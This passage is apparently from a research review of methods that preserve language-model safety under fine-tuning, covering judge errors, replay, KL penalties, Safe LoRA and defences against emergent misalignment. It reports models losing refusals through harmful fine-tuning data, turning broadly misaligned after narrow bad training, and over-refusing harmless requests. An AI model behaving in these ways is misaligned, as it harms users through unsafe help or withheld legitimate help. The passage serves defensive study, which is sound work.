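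The researchers also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. High values suggest incoherent writing. Across the Qwen-4B checkpoints, harm rates rose with perplexity. They conclude that Llama Guard had misclassified a lack of ability as a lack of safety.

So the 43-point drop may have happened mostly because Qwen-4B could write sentences again once Safe LoRA had removed part of the weight change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA reduced incoherence in the Llama models on these tasks. That is useful, since a customer may want a model that can still hold a conversation, but it isn't evidence that Safe LoRA preserved refusals. The verdict for all eight rows is "cannot be told". This includes the BoolQ rows, where Safe LoRA shows no benefit, because the harm rates there may be just as unreliable.

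Incoherence can also make a model look safe, as it did when GPT-4 was the judge in Rosati and colleagues' demonstration. Whether incoherence raises or lowers a safety score depends on the judge, so the score can't be interpreted without checking that the replies make sense.

One remedy is to give such replies their own label. The judge prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one label for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful content. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 311 Swahili replies from Llama-3-8B, finding 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. Counting the invalid replies as safe would give an attack success rate of 41%, and counting them as unsafe would give 72%. The label isn't fully reliable, since Claude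 Haiku 4.5 found only 71 invalid replies in the same language.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task, because a model that answers only with a letter could still choose a harmful option, and an ordinary safety benchmark wouldn't detect that.

### Judge error on readable answers

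Fine-tuning can cause an automatic judge to make errors even when the model's answers are readable. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Across three runs, the judge flagged 17.9% of Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%.

They then asked native Korean speakers to read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. One author also read answers blind and detected no clear rise. The loss of safety was probably real, but the judge's figure was too high.

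A simpler check pointed to a similar problem. The researchers ran the same judge on answers to harmless prompts. A judge that reacts only to harm should flag about as many of these answers after fine-tuning as before, but it flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers and 3.7 points more of the English ones. The check is imperfect, because the prompts sound dangerous and a model that refuses less will answer more of them. Still, the gap between plain LoRA and Safe LoRA for Llama-8B on GSM8K was also about 3.7 points. Llama Guard may react differently from the judge that Nikkumbh and colleagues used, but running it on XSTest's harmless prompts would have helped to show whether it does.

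Their experiment also supports measuring task performance first. Fine-tuning on the 1,800 instructions made the model less safe and also worse at following instructions, lowering its score from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then trained the model to write one-sentence news summaries, and its ROUGE score rose by 8.2 points, partly because the summaries got shorter. The rate of flagged Korean answers still rose, but by 4.5 points instead of 12.7.

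### Benchmarks that disagree

The choice of safety questions can also reverse a conclusion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues split their 1,840 requests by source, they found that training Llama-8B on GSM8K left its harm rate well below the starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on the BeaverTails questions with clearly harmful intent. Researchers who used only one of these sets could therefore conclude that maths training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which they chose. The main Safe LoRA results combine all four sources, so they don't show whether the method helped on each.

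Seth and colleagues found an even wider disagreement between two common sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, the same checkpoint refused 79.5% of the HarmBench requests and 22.1% of the AdvBench requests.

General benchmarks can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. In another test, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on adversarial questions about fair lending, the share of answers that used a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

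## Head-to-head comparisons of continual-learning methods

Safe LoRA's results changed with the model, the task and the checkpoint, so methods tested in separate papers are hard to compare. In December 2025, Alssum and colleagues tested nine protective methods on the same tasks and reported a task score with every ASR. Six are continual-learning methods, applied with safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second.

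### How the methods differ

The main continual-learning methods each restrain something different.

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty described earlier, restrains weights. It uses the Fisher information matrix to estimate how much each weight matters to safety, and λ sets its strength.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) restrains the model's internal states on the customer's own data. It adds β · ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖², where x is a training example and h is the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the next word.
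- Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) restrains individual steps. Where the task and safety gradients conflict, it makes the same subtraction as SafeGrad. The new step is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a small enough step leaves the error on the sampled safety examples unchanged.
- Dark experience replay (DER) restrains outputs on stored safety examples. It adds λ · ‖f(x) − z‖², where f(x) is the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next word) and z is the logits that the starting model gave for the same example.
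- MagMax merges weights after training. It calculates how far each weight has moved from the base model, Δ = θ − θ_base, once after safety training and once after task training. For each weight it keeps whichever Δ is larger, multiplies it by a factor λ and adds it to the base weight.

LwF and DER look similar but apply their penalties to different data. LwF discourages the model from changing how it processes the task examples, even though learning the task requires much of that change. DER penalizes changes only on safety examples, so the model can learn the task freely unless doing so also changes how it responds to those examples.

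The sixth method, Refresh Learning, replays safety examples but adds a small "unlearning" step before each training step, to stop the model from memorising old data too closely.

### Results on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained base models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K maths, SST-2 film reviews or Python code, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies to three sets of harmful requests.

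These are the results for Llama-2-7B. Each pair is the task score followed by the ASR.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.8 / 66.0 | 95.4 / 6.2 | 20.7 / 46.4 |
| EWC | 23.8 / 44.8 | 92.2 / 1.6 | 8.5 / 8.7 |
| LwF | 20.4 / 2.7 | 94.5 / 2.1 | 18.9 / 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 22.6 / 0.9 | 95.4 / 1.6 | 20.7 / 0.4 |
| DER | 22.0 / 0.5 | 94.4 / 0.7 | 18.9 / 0.5 |
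| Refresh Learning | 22.0 / 0.2 | 87.3 / 0.2 | 20.1 / 0.0 |
| MagMax | 22.8 / 16.0 | 90.4 / 2.2 | 14.6 / 9.3 |

EWC failed in opposite ways on two tasks. On code it cut ASR from 46.4% to 8.7%, which would look like success on its own, but the model solved only 14 of 164 programming problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. On maths the model learned nearly as much as with plain fine-tuning but remained unsafe.

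Plain fine-tuning on maths did far more damage here than in most of the runs by Cao and colleagues, who used released chat models. Safety that comes from one short round of training on a base model may be easier to lose. The size of the protection in this table may therefore not carry over to chat models with more thorough safety training.

### Working without the starting score

None of the tables lists the starting model's task score. For maths, the nearest substitute is a GSM8K score of about 4.3%, which Huang and colleagues measured after training the same base model on safety data alone. With that figure, the acquisition shares on maths would be 0.95 for EWC, 0.89 for A-GEM, 0.86 for DER and 0.79 for LwF. But the two groups used different safety data, and a score that low may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

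Even with no starting score, the tables set a limit on how much a model can have learned. If a method scores below plain fine-tuning, its acquisition share is highest when the starting score is zero, so

acquisition share ≤ T_method / T_plain

EWC's share on code is therefore at most 8.5 / 20.7, or 0.41, and MagMax's is at most 0.71, so both fail on code whatever the starting score was.

This upper limit can't show that a method passes. DER's share on code is at most 0.91, but it would be 0.68 if the starting model could already solve 15% of the problems. A-GEM is the exception on this task. It scored exactly the same as plain fine-tuning, so its share is 1 for any starting score below 20.7%, and its ASR was 46 points lower. It remains unclear whether plain fine-tuning taught the model much code, and whether a gentler plain run would also have been safe.

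Small differences in these scores mean little. The maths test had 500 questions, so the 2.8-point gap between DER and plain fine-tuning is 14 questions, about one standard error of the difference. On film reviews, plain fine-tuning caused no serious safety problem, so the low ASRs there are weak evidence that any method preserves safety.

### Harmful examples in the customer's data

In a second set of experiments, Alssum and colleagues replaced some task examples with harmful requests and harmful answers, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. With plain fine-tuning, Llama-2's maths score fell from 24.8% on clean data to 22.4% at 10% harmful data and 21.4% at 30%. A method therefore has to be compared with plain fine-tuning on the same mixture.

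| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.4 / 76.7 | 49.8 / 83.7 | 30.4 / 78.8 |
| DER | 20.8 / 2.3 | 48.2 / 7.1 | 32.6 / 4.0 |
| LwF | 20.4 / 2.7 | 36.6 / 12.5 | 28.2 / 11.1 |
| Lisa | 20.0 / 1.8 | 48.4 / 19.5 | 21.0 / 0.6 |

Each pair is again the maths score and the ASR. Lisa had the lowest ASR on Gemma, but the model answered 47 fewer questions correctly than the plainly fine-tuned one. Lisa's acquisition share there is at most 0.69 and LwF's on Mistral is at most 0.73, so both results fail. DER scored within eight questions of plain fine-tuning on Mistral and above it on Gemma, and its ASR was more than 70 points lower on both models.

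A-GEM was less effective against harmful data, and its ASR on Llama-2 after maths training rose from 0.9% to 16.6%. A-GEM never trains the model toward refusals, whereas DER pulls the model's outputs back toward them at every step. The replay baseline SafeInstr had a lower ASR than A-GEM, at 5.8%, and its maths score of 21.4% was three questions above DER's.

At 30% harmful data, DER's ASR was only 4.8%, with a maths score of 20.6%. LwF's ASR jumped from 2.7% at 10% harmful data to 55.6% at 20%. However, five of LwF's six main results for Llama-2 at 10% harmful data match its results on clean data to the decimal, which is unlikely for separate training runs. If someone copied the clean results into the second table by mistake, LwF's protection may have already begun to weaken by 10%.

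DER also needed few safety examples. Reducing the stored set from 250 to 50 raised its ASR on Llama-2 from 2.3% to 3.5%, while the maths score went from 20.8% to 21.8%.

### One set of training settings

Every run used LoRA at rank 8, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of five, and three epochs. Using the same settings throughout keeps the researchers from tuning their favourite method more carefully than its rivals, but it also means each method is tested at only one point on its learning-forgetting curve.

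EWC's penalty was too strong for code and too weak for maths. A different λ for each task might have given a much better trade-off, or might have moved the model along the same poor trade-off curve. The paper neither reports nor varies λ or β. LwF's low maths score on Mistral could likewise come from the method or from a β that happened to suit Llama-2.

The shared settings also leave the plain baseline untuned. A lower learning rate might have protected these models too, as it did in the sweeps by Kim and colleagues, but it would also have reduced learning by an amount that nobody measured.

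DER's results rate "cannot be told" on the four tests because the starting score is missing, the baseline is untuned and each setting has only one reported result. Still, the gaps in attack success rate (ASR) are probably too large to come from variation between runs, and on Mistral and Gemma the DER model scored about as well as the plainly fine-tuned model or better. Reporting the starting scores and running plain fine-tuning at a few learning rates would mostly settle whether DER preserved safety or just learned less.

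### Over-refusal as a cost of replay

Task scores don't reveal over-refusal, so Alssum and colleagues also tested three methods on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are the refusal rates, averaged over three benchmarks, after training on data that was 10% harmful:

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
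| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

DER and Lisa train on stored safety examples, while LwF does not. Models trained with DER or Lisa refused many more harmless requests than those trained with LwF. The researchers suggest that extra safety data makes a model more sensitive to anything that looks harmful.

But the table again omits the starting model. If that model already refused 14% of these requests, DER preserved its over-refusal along with its safety, and plain fine-tuning removed both. Replay increased over-refusal only if the refusal rate afterward is higher than the starting rate.

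### Separating two kinds of replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide the missing comparison. Their October study separates two things that replay can do: train the model on written refusals, or keep its outputs close to the starting model's. The training loss is

task loss + β · error on the stored answers + α · squared distance from the starting model's logits

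Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four combinations. Both at 0 is plain fine-tuning, only β at 1 is text replay, and only α at 1 is DER. The stored set contains 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers.

They fine-tuned chat models on three tasks in a row: code completion, German news summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples each. The table gives results after all three tasks. The code score measures how closely the model's code matches the correct text. The last two columns measure over-refusal.

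| Model and method | Code score | ASR | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 9.8 | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1 | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Text replay | 53.2 | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| DER | 53.9 | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 53.6 | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 7.3 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.8 | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
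| Text replay | 53.4 | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| DER | 53.9 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 53.7 | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

A failure to learn can't explain these differences in safety, because every acquisition share on code is at least 0.98, measured from a known starting score that left plenty of room for improvement. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected format, since a chat model that explains its code instead of just completing it would start with a low score, but that applies equally to every method.

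Text replay made Mistral much safer than it was before fine-tuning, and also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. DER mostly preserved each model's starting behavior, which was good for Llama because it started safe but a problem for Mistral, which initially answered half of the harmful requests. On Llama, DER kept over-refusal near its starting level on both benchmarks. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard was therefore much higher with DER than with plain fine-tuning (74.9% against 11.1%) because Llama already had a high rate before any fine-tuning.

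The mix of stored examples also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado changed the stored set to half refusals and half helpful answers on Mistral, with both kinds of replay and two of the task orders. Refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points, and ASR rose by 1 to 6 points.

The order of the tasks can change how unsafe plain fine-tuning looks. Llama's ASR rose to only 10.4% when it trained on science questions first, but the final ASR averaged 47.7% when they came last. A comparison of methods therefore needs to use the same task order for each method.

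Unlike most others, the study controlled for the number of training steps. Replay runs had 1,032 steps per task and the original plain fine-tuning runs had 936, so the researchers repeated plain fine-tuning with the same batches and number of steps as replay. Its average ASR changed by at most 3.3 points. They also repeated one task order with three seeds. On Llama, plain fine-tuning ended at 41.0 ± 2.5% and DER at 4.2 ± 2.2%.

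DER on Llama meets every test except the third, which brings it closer to passing than any result from Alssum and colleagues. It doesn't meet the third because plain fine-tuning used only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴. The strict verdict is therefore "cannot be told", though a plain fine-tuning run would have to be about 35 points safer at the same code score to overturn the result.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. In Mistral, DER left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.976, but had an ASR of 46.7%. Text replay and plain fine-tuning rotated it by similar amounts (cosine similarities of 0.718 and 0.737), but their ASRs were 1.0% and 69.6%, respectively. Closeness to the starting model's internal states, like closeness to its weights,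 therefore does not measure safety.

They report no task scores for Safe LoRA, so we can't tell how much learning its edit removed. On Llama, it reduced ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but partly undoing the fine-tuning would produce the same pattern. ASR moved 55% of the way back to its starting value, and over-refusal 53%. On Mistral, a threshold that edited nearly everything brought ASR to 50.4%, close to the starting 52.1%.

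### Leaving out the examples that change the model most

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, propose a method that uses no safety data. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the error on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Calculate the size of the gradient that each remaining example produces.
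3. Train on the examples closest to the median size, keeping a number equal to 20% of the batch.

The examples with the largest gradients are those where the model's answer differs most from the training answer. Training on them may damage safety the most, but the model may also learn the most from them. In the Dolly dataset, they were mostly short-answer questions, with answers averaging 11.5 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 54.6 for the middle group.

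The researchers trained three chat models on Dolly, then maths, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension, with three seeds. They reported scores after each stage, so the gain from medical training can be calculated. The acquisition share below measures each method's gain from its own score before medical training, and the ASR is averaged over all four stages. O-LoRA trains each new task's LoRA matrices to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

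| Model and method | Medical score, before → after | Acquisition share | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 55.5 → 59.4 | 1.00 | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 55.2 → 58.3 | 0.79 | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 55.2 → 59.1 | 1.00 | 6.8% |
| Gradient selection | 54.7 → 55.1 | 0.10 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 57.1 → 61.1 | 1.00 | 36.7% |
| Random selection | 57.5 → 60.3 | 0.70 | 31.1% |
| O-LoRA | 56.3 → 61.0 | 1.18 | 16.5% |
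| Gradient selection | 56.7 → 58.7 | 0.50 | 10.2% |

Gradient selection had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both models and learned the least medicine. On Qwen3-4B it learned almost none, while O-LoRA learned as much as plain fine-tuning with nearly the same ASR. These medical results fail the second test, although plain fine-tuning gained only about four points, so each method's share of that gain is approximate.

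On reading comprehension, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B gained 13.9 points with gradient selection and 14.2 with plain fine-tuning, so gradient selection kept 98% of the gain. The average attack success rate was 18.3% with gradient selection and 44.2% with plain fine-tuning. The method therefore doesn't always prevent learning. The verdict on this task is "cannot be told", because plain fine-tuning used only one learning rate and the attack success rate is averaged over every stage of training.

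Bach and colleagues emphasise the average score across maths, medicine and reading. On Qwen3-4B, gradient selection averaged 58.1% and plain fine-tuning 54.2%. Most of that lead comes from retaining maths. At the end of training, the model with gradient selection scored 61.8% on maths and the plain one 40.4%, even though the plain model had initially learned more maths. Training on 10% of each batch instead of 20% raised the average further, to 59.3%, which suggests that the average doesn't mainly measure learning.

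Random selection is a useful control for the effect of training on less data. On Qwen2.5-7B, it accounted for 5.6 of the 26.5 points by which gradient selection reduced ASR. Another control, gradient clipping, limits the size of each gradient. It reduced ASR only to 31.2%, and the researchers conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. But the AdamW optimizer rescales gradients before each step, so clipping them may barely shorten the steps. A lower learning rate would have been a better test of the effect of update size.

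The judge, Llama Guard 3, may also have made the damage from plain fine-tuning look worse than it was. It labelled many one-letter replies unsafe in tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and training on medical exam questions also teaches a model to give short answers.

### When the safety method itself learns nothing

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, compared plain LoRA with three safety methods in 216 runs. The runs covered every combination of the four methods, three models of one to three billion parameters, three domains (healthcare, legal and financial), clean and deliberately misleading data, and three seeds. One of the models, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful requests before training, so it had no refusals to preserve.

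In the other two models, plain fine-tuning raised ASR by 3.3 points on average, and none of the methods reduced it:

- Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, changed ASR by less than a point on average. The training logs explain why. The error stayed at about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is its value when a model can't tell the two answers apart. The safety method had failed to learn.
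- Replay raised ASR by another 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma-2 2B on clean healthcare data. The "safety" examples were mostly helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma on similar examples alone raised its ASR from 1.5% to 24.5%.
- Merging with a safety-trained adapter raised ASR by 1.3 points. An earlier version of the code had added the LoRA matrices separately instead of adding the weight changes they produce. With that mistake, the rise was 9.1 points.

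The replay result raises concerns about the data but does not refute replay. For legal and financial data, the replay runs also used about four times as many task examples as the plain runs. That difference can't explain the largest rise, which was in healthcare, where both sets of runs used the same task examples. Results also varied widely between seeds. Three replay runs of Gemma on clean financial data ended with ASRs of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

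The study defines learning as a lower error on held-out examples from each field, but it doesn't compare that error across the four methods. We therefore can't tell whether any of the three learned, and none of them reduced harm anyway.

A scoring error nearly led to another false conclusion. The scoring program looked for refusals such as "I can't" but missed those with a curly apostrophe, so Llama 3.2 1B appeared to have an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.2% after legal training. The corrected figure was 10.2%.

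### What a shared toolkit standardises

Differences in set-up make it hard to combine these studies. *SafeTuneBed* found that researchers had tested more than 60% of 24 recent defences on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Its toolkit standardises seven training sets and their sizes, the proportion of harmful examples, the interface for adding a method, the record of settings and the safety tests.

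Lisa's results vary between papers. In the Llama-2 experiments by Alssum and colleagues, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) on maths from 76.7% to 1.8%. In *SafeTuneBed*, which used a chat version of Llama-2, Lisa's ASR reached 49% with 30% harmful data, compared with over 62% for plain LoRA. On harmless data, it was sometimes less safe than plain LoRA. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, Lisa lowered a harmfulness score by 5.5 to 12.5 points on film reviews. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, Lisa's harmfulness score was 52.45, against an average of 70.7 for plain fine-tuning.

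But the toolkit doesn't standardise how to measure learning. Its two usefulness tests, MMLU and MT-Bench, cover general abilities rather than the training task. Plain LoRA and Lisa both stayed near 46% on MMLU and between 6.8 and 7.0 on MT-Bench, whatever the proportion of harmful data. The toolkit's own comparison of Lisa, Safe LoRA and another defence, Vaccine, therefore gets the verdict "cannot be told" under the four tests.

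The gap would be easy to close because five of the seven training sets have labels or reference answers that a program can score, and the toolkit lets researchers add a new test as a plug-in.

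## Tests on tasks the starting model cannot do

Many published results are hard to judge because the starting model could already do part of the task, or because its score is missing. Using a task on which the starting model scores near zero avoids both problems. The acquisition share is then the method's score divided by plain fine-tuning's score, and a good score must come from training.

A task the starting model cannot do also helps identify methods that protect a model by limiting how much it changes. A model that already solves most maths problems needs to change very little to do well on them, so a penalty on change hardly lowers its score. But if a task requires answers the starting model would almost never give, the model has to change a lot, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that leaves the score at zero.

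### Why most of these tests concern emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Researchers testing a defence check whether the model learned a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad advice, and whether that behaviour spread. Safety-trained models rarely give bad advice, so its rate starts near zero and has plenty of room to rise. If the defence stops all learning, the rate stays near zero, and researchers can see that the model failed to learn.

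The starting model could probably give bad advice but has learned not to, so bad advice isn't quite a task it cannot do. The broadest comparison of defences therefore also includes harmless tasks that are new to the model.

### Five defences

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences that a company selling fine-tuning could apply during training. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

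- They calculate the KL penalty, whose strength is λ, on the customer's own training examples.
- LDIFS adds a penalty on the squared distance between the new model's internal activations and the starting model's at every fifth layer.
- Persona-vector steering starts from an "evil" direction, the difference between the model's average activations when it follows an evil prompt and a helpful one. The researchers add α times this direction to the activations during training and leave it out afterwards. Because the added direction already makes the model more evil, training has less reason to change the weights that way.
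- Inoculation prompting does something similar in words. Every training example carries the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which is absent when people use the model.
- Interleaving is a form of replay. It mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers, equal to 5% of the training data in the main experiments. Most replay methods for preserving refusals store harmful requests instead.

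Their own proposal is to select the replay examples. They score each candidate by

(error of misaligned models − error of the aligned model) / (error of the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low errors from dominating the ranking. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much harder to predict than the aligned model does. They keep the highest-scoring examples and drop refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

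### Arithmetic with swapped operators

For a task that conflicts with what the model already knows, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic expressions to simplify. Tier 0 uses the normal meanings of the operators, and the higher tiers change them. In tier 1, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. They also used FoQA, which asks questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

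| Method | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Persona steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Selected replay | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

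The model trained with the KL penalty scored highest on normal arithmetic (tier 0), 11 points above plain fine-tuning, but it learned nothing on the swapped operators. A researcher who tested only tier 0 could have reported that the penalty improves learning.

The printed formula doesn't fully explain the zeros. Suppose the starting model gives the correct new answer with a tiny probability p. If it learns nothing, its task error is log(1/p) and it pays no penalty. If it learns the answer perfectly, its task error is zero and its KL divergence is log(1/p), so the total is

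λ · log(1/p)

Kaczér and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so learning the answer adds a tenth as much to the loss as not learning it. Training should therefore favour learning. Perhaps the model failed to learn the new rules because their code summed the divergence over all the words in an answer but averaged the task error, which would make the penalty much stronger than it looks. Or the penalty may have slowed learning so much that one epoch was too short. They report only one penalty strength on this task, so a weaker penalty might have let the model learn.

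The KL penalty did no harm on Faroese, possibly because the answers are word-for-word excerpts from the passage. An exact-match test gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence, so the model may have started at zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format. A model that reads some Faroese might only need to learn to copy the right words and stop, which is a smaller change than replacing a confident answer with a different one.

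Every score in the table comes from a single run, but the researchers repeated part of the Faroese experiment with five seeds. Plain fine-tuning scored 40.7 ± 0.7% and persona steering 48.9 ± 0.2%. They suggest that steering may prevent overfitting. The eight-point gain also suggests that plain fine-tuning had poor settings, because an "evil" vector has no obvious connection with Faroese. The repeat didn't include the KL penalty, so the penalty's three-point lead still comes from one run.

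### Narrow bad behaviour as a measure of learning

In their tests of emergent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues trained on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They measured general misalignment on 24 open-ended questions, and narrow misalignment on 30 held-out questions in the same field as the training data. The table shows averages across the four datasets. In the acquisition share, narrow misalignment is the task score.

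| Method | General misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Acquisition share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.52 |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 1.01 |
| Persona steering, α = 5 | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.62 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 0.97 |
| Random replay, 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 0.99 |
| Selected replay, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 1.02 |

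Selected replay cut general misalignment by an average of 94% across the four datasets, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour fully. The KL penalty reduced general misalignment nearly as much, but the model learned only half as much of the narrow behaviour, a difference that would not show up if only general misalignment were measured. LDIFS allowed full learning but gave no protection against general misalignment.

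With persona steering, the model learned swapped operators and Faroese about as well as with plain fine-tuning, or better, but picked up only 17% as much of the bad legal advice. The method seems to obstruct bad behaviour in particular rather than learning in general, which a company that sells fine-tuning might welcome. The KL penalty did badly on both the narrow behaviour and the swapped operators. A low score on the narrow bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a method prevents useful learning, and researchers need a harmless new task to check whether it does.

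The measure is also noisy, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. After plain fine-tuning on the security data, the judge rated 44% of the narrow answers incoherent and only 17% misaligned. Incoherence doesn't explain the success of selected replay, since 13% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 18% after plain fine-tuning. It is more of a concern for random replay, where adding harmless examples equal to 50% of the training data reduced general misalignment to 0.4%, but 26% of general answers were incoherent.

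Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of each defence. These are the averages for the KL penalty:

| λ | General misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Acquisition share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% | 1.01 |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% | 0.03 |

The row for 0.1 differs slightly from the previous table because the paper prints two sets of scores for legal advice. With a KL penalty of 0.3, the model was as well behaved in general as the starting model but learned only a tenth of the task. At 0.03 it learned almost all of it, and general misalignment was still 43% lower than with plain fine-tuning, so a weak KL penalty does give some protection.

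Increasing the strength of selected replay, by contrast, reduced forgetting without reducing learning. Raising the added data from 1% to 50% lowered general misalignment from 9.6% to 0.2%, while narrow misalignment stayed at about 36%.

The main comparison also understates how much learning persona steering can preserve. On medical advice, the researchers chose α = 5, which cut general misalignment from 19.8% to 0.2% but lowered the acquisition share to 0.57. With α = 1.5, misalignment still fell to 1.5%, and the share was 0.96. On legal advice, however, even the weakest setting reduced the model's learning by 40%.

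Results on the larger Qwen2.5-32B are less favourable to selected replay at 5%. General misalignment fell from 30.3% to 4.5%, a reduction of 85%, and narrow misalignment fell slightly, from 44.4% to 40.7%. With 50% added data, general misalignment was 0.3% and narrow misalignment was 41.3%. Inoculation prompting protected the larger model much better than the smaller one, but the larger model also learned less, with an acquisition share of at most 0.71. All emergent-misalignment scores, for both model sizes, come from single runs.

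### Learning by reinforcement

In a separate experiment, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. The table shows the average and standard deviation, over three seeds, of accuracy on 100 held-out problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Acquisition share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.3 ± 1.7% | 0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 90.7 ± 2.9% | 1 |
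| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.5% | 0.88 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.3 | 78.3 ± 2.9% | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, strength 1.0 | 61.3 ± 2.4% | −0.20 |
| Persona steering, α = 1 | 66.0 ± 10.0% | −0.01 |
| Persona steering, α = 5 | 38.3 ± 10.5% | −1.15 |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0 ± 4.4% | 1.01 |
| Random replay, 5% | 91.3 ± 3.4% | 1.02 |

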